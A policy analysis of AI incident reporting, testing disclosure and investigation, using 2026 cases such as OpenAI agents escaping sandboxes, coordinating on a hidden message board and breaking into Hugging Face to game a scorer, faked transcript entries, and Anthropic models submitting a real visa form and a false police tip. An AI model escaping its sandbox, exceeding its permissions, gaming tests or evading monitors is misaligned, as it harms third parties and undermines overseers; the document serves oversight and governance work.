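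Some secrecy is justified. Developers could train their models on published test questions, which would then measure memory rather than ability. A detailed account of how a model broke into a network would help others do the same, and a list of what the NSA considers hard would reveal something about what the agency can do. These reasons justify hiding the questions and methods, but not the verdict, the general kinds of ability tested or the number of models that crossed the threshold.

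CAISI's work on ChatGPT Agent is a good model for disclosing test results. OpenAI described the flaws in outline about two months after the July tests. This follows the normal practice of security researchers, who tell the company first, give it time to fix the problem and then publish. For results that have to stay classified, a congressional committee or an inspector with clearance could check that the NSA had applied the same threshold to every company. The order lets officials share assessments with developers "as appropriate", but gives developers no right to see the assessments of their own models.

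### Findings that nobody has to act on

If a test by AISI or CAISI finds something alarming, the developer can still release the model. An Illinois auditor can recommend improvements, but the audit provisions don't require the developer to adopt them. The attorney general also gets a redacted copy of the audit and can act if it reveals a breach of the law itself. If it reveals an unsafe practice that doesn't break any law, the company decides whether to change it.

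A modest remedy would require the developer to state publicly, within a fixed time, what it had changed in response to each serious finding, or why it had changed nothing. This would cost little, and it would have forced OpenAI to address AISI's result in its launch announcement. A stronger rule would block a release until the developer had dealt with findings above an agreed level of danger.

Developers object that they would share less if every finding could be used against them, and where testing is voluntary, they could do so. OpenAI could end AISI's early access to its models within a day. The Commission can attach consequences to its findings because it can fine a developer that refuses it access. Britain and the United States would have to make access compulsory before they could do the same.

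## Requiring developers to report incidents

Incidents reveal model behavior that evaluators did not think to test for, but in 2026 governments rarely had a right to be told about them. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from the think tank GovAI, notes that the public learned of that year's incidents only from independent researchers, government testers, AI companies and the firms their agents had broken into.

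NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of slides from a May 2026 workshop, defines incident reporting as formal notification to a designated government body. Information sharing is a less formal, continuous exchange among developers, researchers and governments. Developers including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have already agreed to share information with each other about exploitable flaws, threats and worrying capabilities, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). The institute found few details of how they use the agreement, which, being among companies, gives no government a right to the information.

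### What counts as an incident

Legislators first have to decide whether developers must report only incidents that caused harm. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) defines incidents broadly to include near misses, events that could have caused harm but did not. Most of the laws are narrower. California officials said that the Hugging Face breach, in which OpenAI's agents broke into another AI company, did not meet the state's reporting threshold. Three of the four events listed in California's SB 53 require death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk. The fourth is a model deceiving its own developer to get round controls, which counts only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

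If the law defines an incident vaguely, the developer decides what to report. In spring 2026, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German wiki. OpenAI knew but did not disclose it, and later said that it was not a security incident and resembled behaviour the company had already reported, according to The Standard's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain*. OpenAI made that judgement alone, though it may have been honest. A law could reduce this discretion by listing reportable events that appear in logs, such as an agent reaching a system outside its permitted list, using a password nobody had given it, copying model weights or switching off a monitor.

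Covering training and internal use matters just as much. The Medicare, Philadelphia and visa cases below all happened while a developer was training or testing a model, so a duty limited to released products would have missed all three. SB 53 covers internal use and requires developers to state in a report whether the incident involved it. The law's harm requirement is a larger obstacle to reporting such cases. GovAI wants every regime to include incidents in training, evaluation and internal use.

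Developers also don't always know about incidents involving their models. The developer of an open-weight model, for instance, may never learn what a downloaded copy has done. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, therefore propose that reporting should span the whole supply chain, including the businesses that deploy agents. They also object to compute thresholds, and would instead consider how autonomous an agent is, where it works and what tools it has. Their proposal would catch more incidents, but it would put the duty on thousands of businesses that don't know how to investigate a model. Requiring these businesses to tell the developer or a public hotline seems enough.

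### Triggers and deadlines in four sets of rules

| Rules | What triggers a report | Deadline | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Access to, changes to or theft of model weights that results in death or injury; harm from a catastrophic risk; loss of control that causes death or injury; serious deception of the developer by a model, outside a test designed to provoke it | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; in the 24-hour case, an authority such as the police |
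| New York, RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Critical safety incidents, defined much as in California | 72 hours after the developer determines that one occurred | The state's new AI office |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious incidents in which the model was involved | Two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure; five for a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights; ten for a death; fifteen for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. All run from when the developer learns of its model's involvement | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
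| US securities rule on cybersecurity incidents | A cybersecurity incident that a listed company judges material to its investors | Four business days after that judgement | Everyone, through a public filing |

The securities rule is the only one in the table that requires disclosure directly to the public, but it is poorly suited to incidents involving rogue agents. It covers the company's own systems and data, which may be unaffected when an agent breaks into somebody else's. Anthropic has had to follow the rule since its shares began trading in November, but a false tip to a police department would hardly be material to a company worth more than a trillion dollars.

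The proposed AI Incident Reporting Act would create a federal duty to report incidents, but neither it nor the other bills in Congress on the subject had become law by early December 2026. In September, CNA described a bill that would make AI companies report dangerous behaviour such as attempts to evade human oversight. A separate Senate bill would give large AI suppliers to the Pentagon 72 hours to report security incidents, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*.

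A broader federal reporting duty is close to taking effect, but it applies to victims of cyberattacks. A 2022 law would generally give operators of critical infrastructure 72 hours to report a substantial cyber incident once they reasonably believe it has happened. The requirement depends on a rule from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which sent the final version to the White House for review on 1 October. MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* says the review was still under way on 11 November. Once the rule takes effect, a power company might have to report a break-in that an AI developer had missed. But the company might not know that an AI agent was responsible, which is one reason GovAI wants more reliable ways to trace agents to their developers.

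### From discovery to publication

Every deadline in the table leaves the developer some control over when the clock starts. Under the securities rule, a company must judge materiality without unreasonable delay, but it can still spend weeks establishing the facts. New York's deadline runs from when the developer determines that an incident occurred, so a slow inquiry postpones it. It would be safer to start the clock when staff have reasonable grounds to suspect an incident, and to accept a short first report that may turn out to be wrong. The European code works roughly this way, and after the initial report the developer sends updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

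Who receives a report affects what developers will disclose and what the recipient can do about it. An emergency office can warn hospitals and police quickly, but it may not understand the technical cause. A regulator such as the European AI Office can follow up with questions and fines, which gives developers a reason to write guarded reports. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* compares nine reporting systems in safety-critical industries and treats whether the recipient is a regulator as one of the main design choices. A developer may also have to file several reports at once, because all fifty US states have data breach laws. A common form would reduce that work without weakening any reporting duty.

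These reports will be of little use if the evidence no longer exists. Developers routinely delete logs and overwrite intermediate versions of a model to save storage. A company that kept its logs for 60 days would have had no record of the Philadelphia tip when it searched 72 days later. The European code requires signatories to keep incident records for at least five years, but that doesn't help if the company deletes the raw logs before it notices the incident. GovAI recommends that the law specify which data developers must preserve.

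The rules differ most on publication, the last step. California exempts incident reports from public-records requests and will publish an anonymised summary each year from 2027. There are so few frontier developers that readers will probably guess which one was behind each incident. OpenAI began its own series of incident reports in September 2026 with six reports, including one on models that hid mistakes from users. It said that the reports were not comprehensive and could not show how often such incidents happen. Voluntary reports like these are useful to researchers, but a company can leave out its most embarrassing incidents.

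### The federal guidance of October 2026

On 16 October 2026, three US agencies (CISA, NIST and the NSA) issued guidance for developers whose agents work on long tasks with little supervision. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* sets out ten voluntary practices and gives the federal government its first detailed vocabulary for describing incidents. A *control incident* happens when an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator set or the operator's ability to oversee it. A *near miss* is an event that creates a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident but does not cause one.

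Unlike an ordinary cybersecurity incident, which targets a computer system, a control incident originates with an AI system. The AI system need not hack anything. It might move money without authorisation or contact a stranger. The definition covers training, evaluation and use, even if the agent affects nobody outside the company. NSA (2026) made this less clear in its press release, which describes control incidents as actions "with real-world impacts". A developer that followed the press release could ignore an agent that disabled a monitor inside the company's own network.

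"Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker told the agent to act. If a criminal hides instructions in a web page and the agent obeys them, the agencies do not treat this prompt injection as the main cause of a control incident. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive at the security company Mitiga calls this a blind spot. Separating the causes makes sense for studying why models misbehave, and existing rules on cyberattacks may cover incidents caused by attackers. But victims need a warning in either case, so a reporting form should accept both kinds of incident.

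The visa case is a good example of what the practices would involve. Anthropic had told a model to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted it there, according to Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*. A developer following the guidance would handle such a case in roughly this order:

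1. Before the test, it limits the agent to a list of approved addresses and routes its traffic through a monitored gateway. The live website would then have been out of reach.
2. During the test, it watches the agent's reasoning and network traffic, and plants "canaries", decoys that raise an alarm if an agent touches them.
3. When a monitor raises an alarm, it automatically stops the agent and pauses similar ones.
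4. It preserves the model's weights, intermediate versions, test environment and logs as far as the investigation needs them, including actions that the system blocked.
5. People verify the key facts, and models from a different family cross-check them, since a model might share the blind spots of its relatives.
6. Before restarting, it rebuilds the environment from clean copies and can replay the incident to confirm that the new controls would catch it.
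7. It tells the State Department, makes any reports the law requires and then shares the technical details with CAISSI and the NSA.

National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* describes most of the later steps.

The agencies also want developers to look beyond the immediate mistake and analyse its root causes. In the visa case, the immediate mistake was submitting a real form, and blocking the State Department's address would fix only that. An investigator would also ask why the practice copy failed, why the model could reach the open internet, why it treated a live government site as an acceptable substitute and why nobody noticed the first application in May.

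One recommendation specific to AI is that developers should recover from an incident during training in a way that neither reinforces the behaviour nor makes it harder to detect in future. Training can only reward or penalise behaviour that the monitors detect, so a model penalised whenever a monitor catches it trespassing might learn either to stop trespassing or to avoid the monitor.

The guidance leaves severity scoring to future work, so for now each company decides which actions are "significant". According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, NIST plans to revise its main incident-response manual and is considering a separate part on misuse, malfunctions and other unintended actions. The current guidance is not legal advice and carries no penalty, but National Law Review expects it to become a benchmark for judging whether a developer behaved reasonably.

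### The White House demand for immediate disclosure

The Super Intelligence Force had gone much further a week before the guidance appeared. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reported on 9 October that the administration would require AI companies to disclose incidents. According to *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026), the Force described prompt notification and repair as a national security obligation, not a voluntary step. Its statement named no penalty. "Mandate" is too strong a word, because the Force has no statutory authority and it is unclear whether any court would enforce its demand.

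Developers may comply anyway, because the Force's leaders run agencies that can investigate them or stop buying from them. But a company that wanted to comply would have had trouble knowing how. At its first formal meeting, on 15 October, the Force assigned Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, to build a reporting system. Stan says the system is meant to give early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (prompts that get past a model's safeguards). That covers more than the control incidents in the guidance. On 17 October, the Force's chairman, Jay Clayton, said developing a reporting process was still a priority, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*. He cited the visa case to explain why the Force was *considering* mandatory reporting, which suggests that the obligation announced on 9 October was not yet a settled rule.

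The Force does not appear to have adopted a reporting process since then. iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* describes its December meeting with the accord's signatories but mentions no reporting form, deadline or point of contact. The recommendations due in February 2027 may include Michael's system. Until that system exists, developers can share information through the voluntary channels in the guidance, but they cannot tell whether "immediately" means within an hour or within a week.

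### Three incidents and their delays

Complaints that a company reported an incident late often combine the time it took to notice the incident with the time it then took to tell anyone. A notification deadline limits only the second. In three cases from 2026, the two can be roughly separated.

| Case | Occurred | Discovered | Government told | Days to discover | Days from discovery to notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
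| OpenAI agent, Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | August | 10 September | 44 to 74 | 10 to 40 |
| Anthropic model, Philadelphia police tip | 18 July | 28 September | 7 October | 72 | 9 |
| Anthropic model, US visa applications | One in May, 19 in August | No date given by Aydogan | 8 October | Unknown | Unknown |

In the Medicare case, an OpenAI agent gained access to a portal belonging to Services Australia, the agency that handles health and welfare payments. OpenAI told the government 84 days later. A rule requiring notice within 72 hours of discovery would have brought that forward by 7 to 37 days, depending on when in August OpenAI found out. California's 15-day deadline could have brought notice forward by up to 25 days, or not at all if OpenAI found out late in the month. Neither deadline would have shortened the period of at least six weeks in which the access went unnoticed.

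Philadelphia police learned 81 days later that an Anthropic model had submitted false information about an unsolved homicide while testing interactions with randomly chosen websites. A filter had marked the submission as spam, so no investigator read it. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* quotes the police as calling the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting" unacceptable. Nearly all of the delay was in detection, since Anthropic notified the police nine days after it found out. A rule requiring notice within 72 hours of discovery would have shortened the delay by six days, and California's 15-day limit would not have shortened it.

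The delay in the visa case is harder to divide between detection and reporting. The State Department learned of the applications 130 to 160 days after the May one and 38 to 68 days after the August ones. If Anthropic found them around the time it found the Philadelphia tip, it took about ten days to notify the department, and detection was again the main problem. If it had found the May application earlier, a reporting deadline might have had a much larger effect, because an investigation in early summer could have prevented the other 19. The department processed none of the applications and found no breach of its systems.

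None of the three incidents would obviously have triggered SB 53's reporting requirement, since nobody has reported any deaths, injuries or catastrophic damage. So a short deadline would have made no difference without a broader definition of a reportable incident.

Better detection requires other measures. With a gateway that logged every outside address, Anthropic could have seen the police website on the day of the test. Victims can also help if agents carry a mark identifying their developer and the developer has an address for complaints, as the guidance recommends. Philadelphia's police could not have complained, though, because a spam filter had removed the tip without their noticing. To shorten such delays, a regulator should ask developers how long they typically take to detect incidents, as well as how long they take to report them.

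### Near misses and the burden of reports

GovAI's first recommendation is to extend mandatory reporting to near misses. The reasoning comes from industries such as aviation, where accidents are too rare for investigators to learn much from them. A near miss often involves the same faulty control as an accident. A single developer might dismiss its own case as an oddity, but if five developers each report that an agent escaped through the same testing software, a regulator can warn the rest before anybody is hurt.

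Suppose a developer runs a million agent tasks a day and its monitors flag one in ten thousand. If it had to report every alert, that one company would file 36,500 reports a year. CAISSI's entire annual budget of $10 million would provide about $274 per report, with nothing left for testing models. Developers would also have to assign engineers to fill out the forms, including some who would otherwise be fixing the controls. CISA heard the same complaint during its long effort to write the reporting rule for critical infrastructure, when many commenters asked for clearer definitions and less overlap with other reporting duties.

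The burden of reporting is a weak reason to exclude near misses, because sorting the reports could reduce it. Developers could file an individual report for any event in which an agent reached an outside system, copied weights or defeated a monitor. They could cover the rest in a quarterly summary, giving the number of events, listing the controls that failed and describing anything new. Officials could then request the full records of a few of those events. NASA's aviation reporting system receives around 100,000 reports a year, which suggests that volume alone need not make such a scheme unworkable, although NASA has had fifty years to develop its system.

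Publishing raw incident counts would be dangerous, because a developer with excellent monitors will find more near misses than one that barely looks, and customers might conclude that the careful company is reckless. The Mitiga executive in TechRadar says that four developers disclosed roughly 30 cases of unauthorised behaviour between July and October, and by his own tally the true total is above 80. He sells security services and has not shown how he counted, but the disclosures may well be incomplete. A regulator could still learn little from them about which of the four has the safest agents.

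### Safe harbours and confidentiality

A useful incident report includes what failed, when staff found out and which warnings they had ignored. Hoefer points out that such candour helps prevent the next incident but could also help a plaintiff, regulator or prosecutor. National Law Review already advises companies to consider putting their lawyers in charge of investigations so that they can keep some findings privileged, meaning protected from disclosure in court. This is sensible advice for the company, but it makes the report less useful to others who want to learn from it.

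A safe harbour is meant to encourage reporting by protecting companies that report early and honestly. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, proposes protection from legal liability that arises from taking part in a reporting scheme. For voluntary schemes, it suggests that each developer pay a deposit and get it back in stages for participating in good faith. GovAI is more cautious and recommends a pilot.

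American pilots have had a similar system for decades. They can report a mistake confidentially to NASA, which removes identifying details before analysing it. If they report within ten days, the aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation. Accidents, crimes and deliberate violations do not qualify. The system appeals to pilots partly because NASA does not regulate them. By contrast, the Super Intelligence Force's leaders include the head of the FTC, so a candid report to the Force could be used in an investigation.

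The case against safe harbours is that they may excuse negligence. A developer could neglect safety and still gain immunity by promptly reporting the incident that resulted. Victims might lose the right to compensation, and the threat of a lawsuit is one of the few pressures that still matter to a company with as much cash as Anthropic. A developer might also report an incident only when it expects a journalist to reveal it. OpenAI acknowledged some incidents, including an intrusion into the RubyGems software repository, only after outsiders had made them public.

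These objections are strong against immunity for the incident itself, but much weaker against protecting the report. A legislature could prevent plaintiffs and prosecutors from using the report as evidence, while leaving them free to prove the same facts from logs, emails and witnesses. The protection should depend on meeting the deadline, preserving the evidence and correcting the fault, and should not apply if the company left out something important. Philadelphia could then still act against Anthropic over a false tip, but it could not use the engineers' account of their mistakes as evidence. This protects developers less than full immunity would, and some will still let their lawyers edit the reports. But developers also risk penalties for failing to report, including a fine of up to $1 million per violation in California, so the law does not have to remove all the risk of reporting candidly.

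Only legislation could bind private plaintiffs and state authorities. The executive branch can offer restraint only in its own prosecutions. The Justice Department announced a Super Intelligence Task Force on 5 November, whose jobs include writing guidance on prosecuting unlawful conduct and evaluating companies' compliance measures, according to Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). That guidance would be an obvious place to promise companies credit for reporting incidents early.

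An incident report that explains how an agent escaped could teach attackers or other models to repeat the method, and it may also contain a customer's data. But keeping reports secret permanently would defeat GovAI's aim of spreading the lessons across the industry. Officials could warn other developers about a flaw at once, then publish the company's name and a plain account of the incident after the company has fixed the problem. The people affected should hear first, since a police department that receives a false tip, for example, cannot wait for an annual summary.

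### The incident channel between Washington and Beijing

An AI agent that escapes from an American data centre can reach a Chinese hospital in less than a second, and Chinese officials might mistake it for a state attack. After President Trump met Xi Jinping, the US government announced on 25 September 2026 that the two countries would set up a channel for AI incidents and a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue". China's statement the next day called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The next exchange was due by November.

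Little else about the channel is public, so it is unclear what would oblige either government to send a message, how quickly it would have to do so, or whether an accident at a private company would count. Neither government can report an incident it doesn't know about. If the Medicare portal had been Chinese, Beijing would have had to wait for OpenAI to discover the access and tell Washington, and then for Washington to decide to pass it on. No American federal law would have required OpenAI to tell Washington. China can order its own developers to report, but it would have to trust the United States not to use an admission as an excuse for tighter chip controls. The two governments might start with incidents that could look like deliberate attacks, because both have a strong interest in explaining those quickly.

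## Investigating an incident, with the Hugging Face breach as the example

After officials receive a report of an incident, somebody still has to find out how it happened, get the problem fixed and check the fix. For an incident involving AI agents, this work has seven steps, and governments can compel some of them far more easily than others.

| Step | What investigators do | What a government can compel in late 2026 |
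|---|---|---|
| Preserve records | Copy logs, agents' written reasoning and model versions before anyone deletes them | Signatories of the European code must keep incident records for five years; American companies must keep evidence once they expect a lawsuit or official inquiry |
| Attribute actions | Link each action to an agent, a model and a developer | Authorities can question a developer they already suspect, but agents need not carry a mark that identifies their developer |
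| Reconstruct events | Put the actions of agents and staff in order | The European Commission can demand documents; American agencies and state attorneys general can subpoena records if they suspect a breach of a law they enforce |
| Find causes | Rerun the model, examine its training and interview staff | The Commission can evaluate a model with outside experts; no US or EU frontier law requires an independent investigation |
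| Require corrections | Decide what the developer must change | The Commission can require a developer to reduce a serious risk; American authorities usually need a court order or a settlement |
| Confirm corrections | Test whether the changes work | The Commission can evaluate the model again; a court can supervise its own order |
| Share the lessons | Tell other developers and the public | Very little |

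The EU has drafted stricter guidance on evidence for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring. According to the law firm Freshfields, the draft says providers should not overwrite data or alter logs that an investigation needs, and should answer authorities within 24 hours. The guidance doesn't apply to general-purpose models like OpenAI's.

### The breach

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. In July 2026 OpenAI was using a set of tasks called ExploitGym to test how well its models could exploit software flaws. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally block hacking so that the results would show the models' full ability. The models ran as agents in sandboxes, closed computing environments meant to keep them off the internet and apart from one another.

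Some of the tasks were probably impossible. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other during the breach came from that group. Agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat. They exchanged messages through an internal service that supplied them with software, and then used the same service to reach the internet. Agents had done both before, as the chronology in OpenAI's technical report shows:

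| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May | Agents in training runs leave each other messages and reach the internet; late in the month, an internal team notices |
| 27 June | A security alert leads responders to the message board; on-call staff advise that the evaluation need not stop |
| 5 to 7 July | After an outage, OpenAI finds that agents have taken over the internal service, replaces it and resumes the tests |
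| 8 July | Agents regain internet access and start a new message board |
| 11 to 13 July | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's production systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the intrusion and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the main model involved |

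The agents used login credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed online, along with flaws in the company's software. They ran code on 41 servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face recovered a record of about 17,600 actions. The company found that the agents had opened five customer datasets, whose names and files suggested links to ExploitGym or a similar benchmark, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*.

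OpenAI was slow to suspect its own agents. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer, to find out whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data. Two days later, agents attacking OpenAI's network set off an alert. Responders then found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face about them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack, and its evidence included the name of an OpenAI server. If the agents had not attacked OpenAI's network, the two companies might have taken much longer to share what they knew.

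OpenAI's handling of the earlier warnings is harder to excuse. Responders knew about the message board on 27 June, yet OpenAI writes that the leaders handling the outage eight days later, on 5 July, were unaware of it. OpenAI concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

### What each investigator could see

Hugging Face could see what the agents did on its own systems. OpenAI had the agents' reasoning, its network records and millions of earlier runs from training and testing. Two outside groups, the model-testing nonprofit METR and the safety research organisation Redwood Research, saw part of OpenAI's material.

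Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) give the outsiders' findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They worked from more than 70,000 messages and files on the agents' board, about 1,300 transcripts of agents' reasoning and actions, and conversations with nine OpenAI researchers. About 1,200 agents had used the board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. About 95% of the agents ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale.

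The investigators disagree about the motive. Hugging Face concluded that the agents were probably after reference solutions, and OpenAI also says that looking up solutions online was a main driver. Wijk and colleagues think the agents mostly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Their explanation fits the evidence better, because within hours of setting up the board the agents had worked out how to produce the correct answers. They kept going because they expected the scorer to reject answers obtained by cheating. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so the attack was pointless even as a way to cheat. Given this motive, hiding the solutions better would not have stopped the agents, but removing the impossible tasks might have.

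Wijk and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in the evidence. The transcripts were so long that they had to use GPT-5.6 Sol to read them, and they could not rule out that a model involved in the attack had misled them about it. About 7% of the transcripts contained small faked entries. By the time OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, agents had gained enough control of the system to alter it, although the investigators think significant changes are unlikely.

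The records from before the breach are in a worse state. According to the version of the report that Redwood Research published, OpenAI told the investigators that replacing the internal service on 6 July had erased every message on the old board. But OpenAI wrote in its technical report that it had preserved the old system's storage. If both statements are true, a copy of the messages may still exist.

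OpenAI also set the terms of the investigation. The outsiders could examine events from 26 June to 13 July and spent six days on the premises. (Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives a start date of 7 July, which is when most of the transcripts begin.) OpenAI could delete any non-public information from their report and allowed them thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. The investigators took no fee, but OpenAI gave them about $400,000 of free computing on its models. They write that the deletions hid nothing important except where they note otherwise. But they admit that their fear of discouraging companies from inviting outsiders again affected some of their editorial decisions.

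Because of these limits, no outsider examined why staff let the evaluation continue on 27 June, or whether OpenAI's fixes work. The investigators also did not see transcripts of the attack on OpenAI's own network. Part of that attack involved another unreleased model from the same family as GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI was about to launch. Mission Local quotes Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the think tank Encode AI, who thought the researchers did a good job but "did not really talk at all about OpenAI's organizational failures".

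Outsiders have also been unable to check OpenAI's finding that the research model's tendency to probe its surroundings grew during a training run that rewarded it. METR has since asked for access that would let outsiders search training data for similar behaviour, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR also wants ablation tests, in which a developer removes part of the training data to find out whether the behaviour disappears. These tests would be expensive for a large model, so they make sense only for the worst incidents.

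### Why the reporting rules did not apply

On 10 August Jonathan Snow, an official at California's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing that the breach "did not meet the threshold" of SB 53. The breach had caused no deaths or injuries and nothing close to a billion dollars of damage. The only provision of the law that could still apply was the one on models that deceive their developers.

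Arnold and Llerena (2026) analyzed that provision in July in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. They doubted that the agents' conduct counted as deception, because nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide it. The faked transcript entries have since made deception much easier to argue. But Arnold and Llerena thought it would be hardest to prove that the deception showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Snow's reading is therefore defensible, though he gave it 16 days before the outside investigators published. New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident the same way, so their laws have the same gap.

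California would have learned little even from a compulsory report, since state laws require not much more than a date and a short summary. Covering more kinds of incident could still have made a difference earlier. If SB 53 had covered near misses, a report on the events of late May would have been due by about the middle of June. A report prompted by the 27 June alert would have been due on 12 July, the second day of the attack, or by 30 June under New York's 72-hour limit. A state emergency office might not have known what to do with such a report, but writing it would probably have made somebody senior at OpenAI read about the message board.

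Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, believes that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the breach. Governor Newsom vetoed that bill in 2024. It would also have required yearly outside audits, but a yearly audit might easily have missed events between May and July.

Foo, in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, quotes an official who said that OpenAI and Anthropic had both informed the European Commission before disclosing the incidents publicly and would send more information. The contents of those notifications are not public. The official left open whether the Commission would follow up formally.

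It is doubtful that OpenAI had to disclose the incident. Küsters points out in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the AI Act exempts testing before a product reaches the market, and that its duty to report serious incidents depends on the product being on the market. In *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) also thinks the rules may not cover the research model. The Commission has a stronger case that they cover GPT-5.6 Sol, because customers were already using it. But its enforcement powers began three weeks after the attack, and the unit responsible had 36 people, according to The Next Web.

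No authority in California or Brussels could require OpenAI to admit independent investigators, to let them choose which period to examine, or to share the lessons with other developers.

### What OpenAI chose and what governments compelled

Almost everything OpenAI did in the first two months was its own decision. It shut down the research model and locked away the weights, hired the security company CrowdStrike, and invited METR and Redwood. It promised more isolated sandboxes, tighter limits on internet access and more monitoring of agents' reasoning. According to its *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning (the stage in which a model practises tasks) for two weeks in August on models it planned to release, and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August.

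These steps were substantial, and a regulator might not have acted as quickly. But OpenAI could also decide when it had done enough. On 20 September, after it had tightened security, an agent in a training run escaped its sandbox and contacted an outside chatbot. California alleges that OpenAI detected this within minutes but that staff did not stop the run for another two hours. If so, OpenAI had become much faster at noticing an escape, which had taken it eleven days in July, but it still had no automatic way to stop one. It then said it would pause other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). No American law required OpenAI to pause, or to get an official's approval before resuming.

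Senator Josh Hawley sent OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, a letter with 16 questions in September, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI faces Senate probe over Hugging Face breach* (2026). A senator's letter is only a request, and a committee has to issue a subpoena to compel an answer. Mission Local reported the same month that members of Congress had demanded key records "to little avail".

The FTC has stronger powers and is investigating several frontier developers. According to CNA, its authority over deceptive companies could cover a company that conceals known security weaknesses. The investigation started before OpenAI disclosed its role in the breach, so the breach did not prompt it, according to Axios' *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026). Neither the FTC nor the Senate appears to have published findings by early December.

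California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has gone furthest, suing OpenAI on 16 November for creating a public nuisance and breaking the state's unfair competition law. According to the complaint, OpenAI told his investigators it had lost control of agents more than 80 times, though it had made only 27 cases public. Not every case was a successful attack, and it isn't clear whether the investigators had to compel OpenAI to disclose the total. Bonta wants a court to order monitoring systems and secure testing environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

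The lawsuit could produce records that OpenAI never gave to METR, such as internal messages about the June alert. It could also make OpenAI's staff more guarded. OpenAI's outside lawyers had hired CrowdStrike to help them, which may let the company keep some of the findings out of court. A state that relies on lawsuits to learn about incidents will often run into this problem.

### How an air-crash investigator works

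One reader, commenting on an online copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, said OpenAI should allow "NTSB-level access and editorial independence", and that a law should require it if companies refuse. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates plane crashes and other serious transport accidents in the United States. It cannot fine an airline or ground its planes; the aviation regulator handles those matters.

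| | NTSB | METR and Redwood at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Can enter the site, test the wreckage and subpoena records and witnesses | Came by invitation and could ask for more data |
| Independence | A federal agency separate from the regulator; decides what to investigate | Unpaid, but OpenAI chose the dates and subjects |
| Publication | Publishes its conclusions and much of the evidence; companies have no veto | OpenAI could delete any non-public information |
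| Blame | Does not decide liability; nobody can use its accident report as evidence in a suit for damages | No special protection for what OpenAI disclosed |

The NTSB also relies on engineers from the companies involved, because they know the aircraft best, but the companies' lawyers and insurers may not take part in the investigation. Investigators of AI incidents could use the same arrangement. They could also follow the rule on cockpit voice recordings, which the NTSB may hear but not release. AI agents' reasoning often contains trade secrets, so investigators could read all of it but publish only what explains the incident.

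Some parts of the air-accident model transfer less well to AI. Airliners have to carry recorders that survive a crash, whereas an AI investigator depends on whatever the developer chose to log. Strong legal powers don't solve this problem. After a panel blew off an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 in January 2024, the NTSB found that the cockpit recorder had overwritten the audio of the event and that Boeing could not produce records of its work on the panel.

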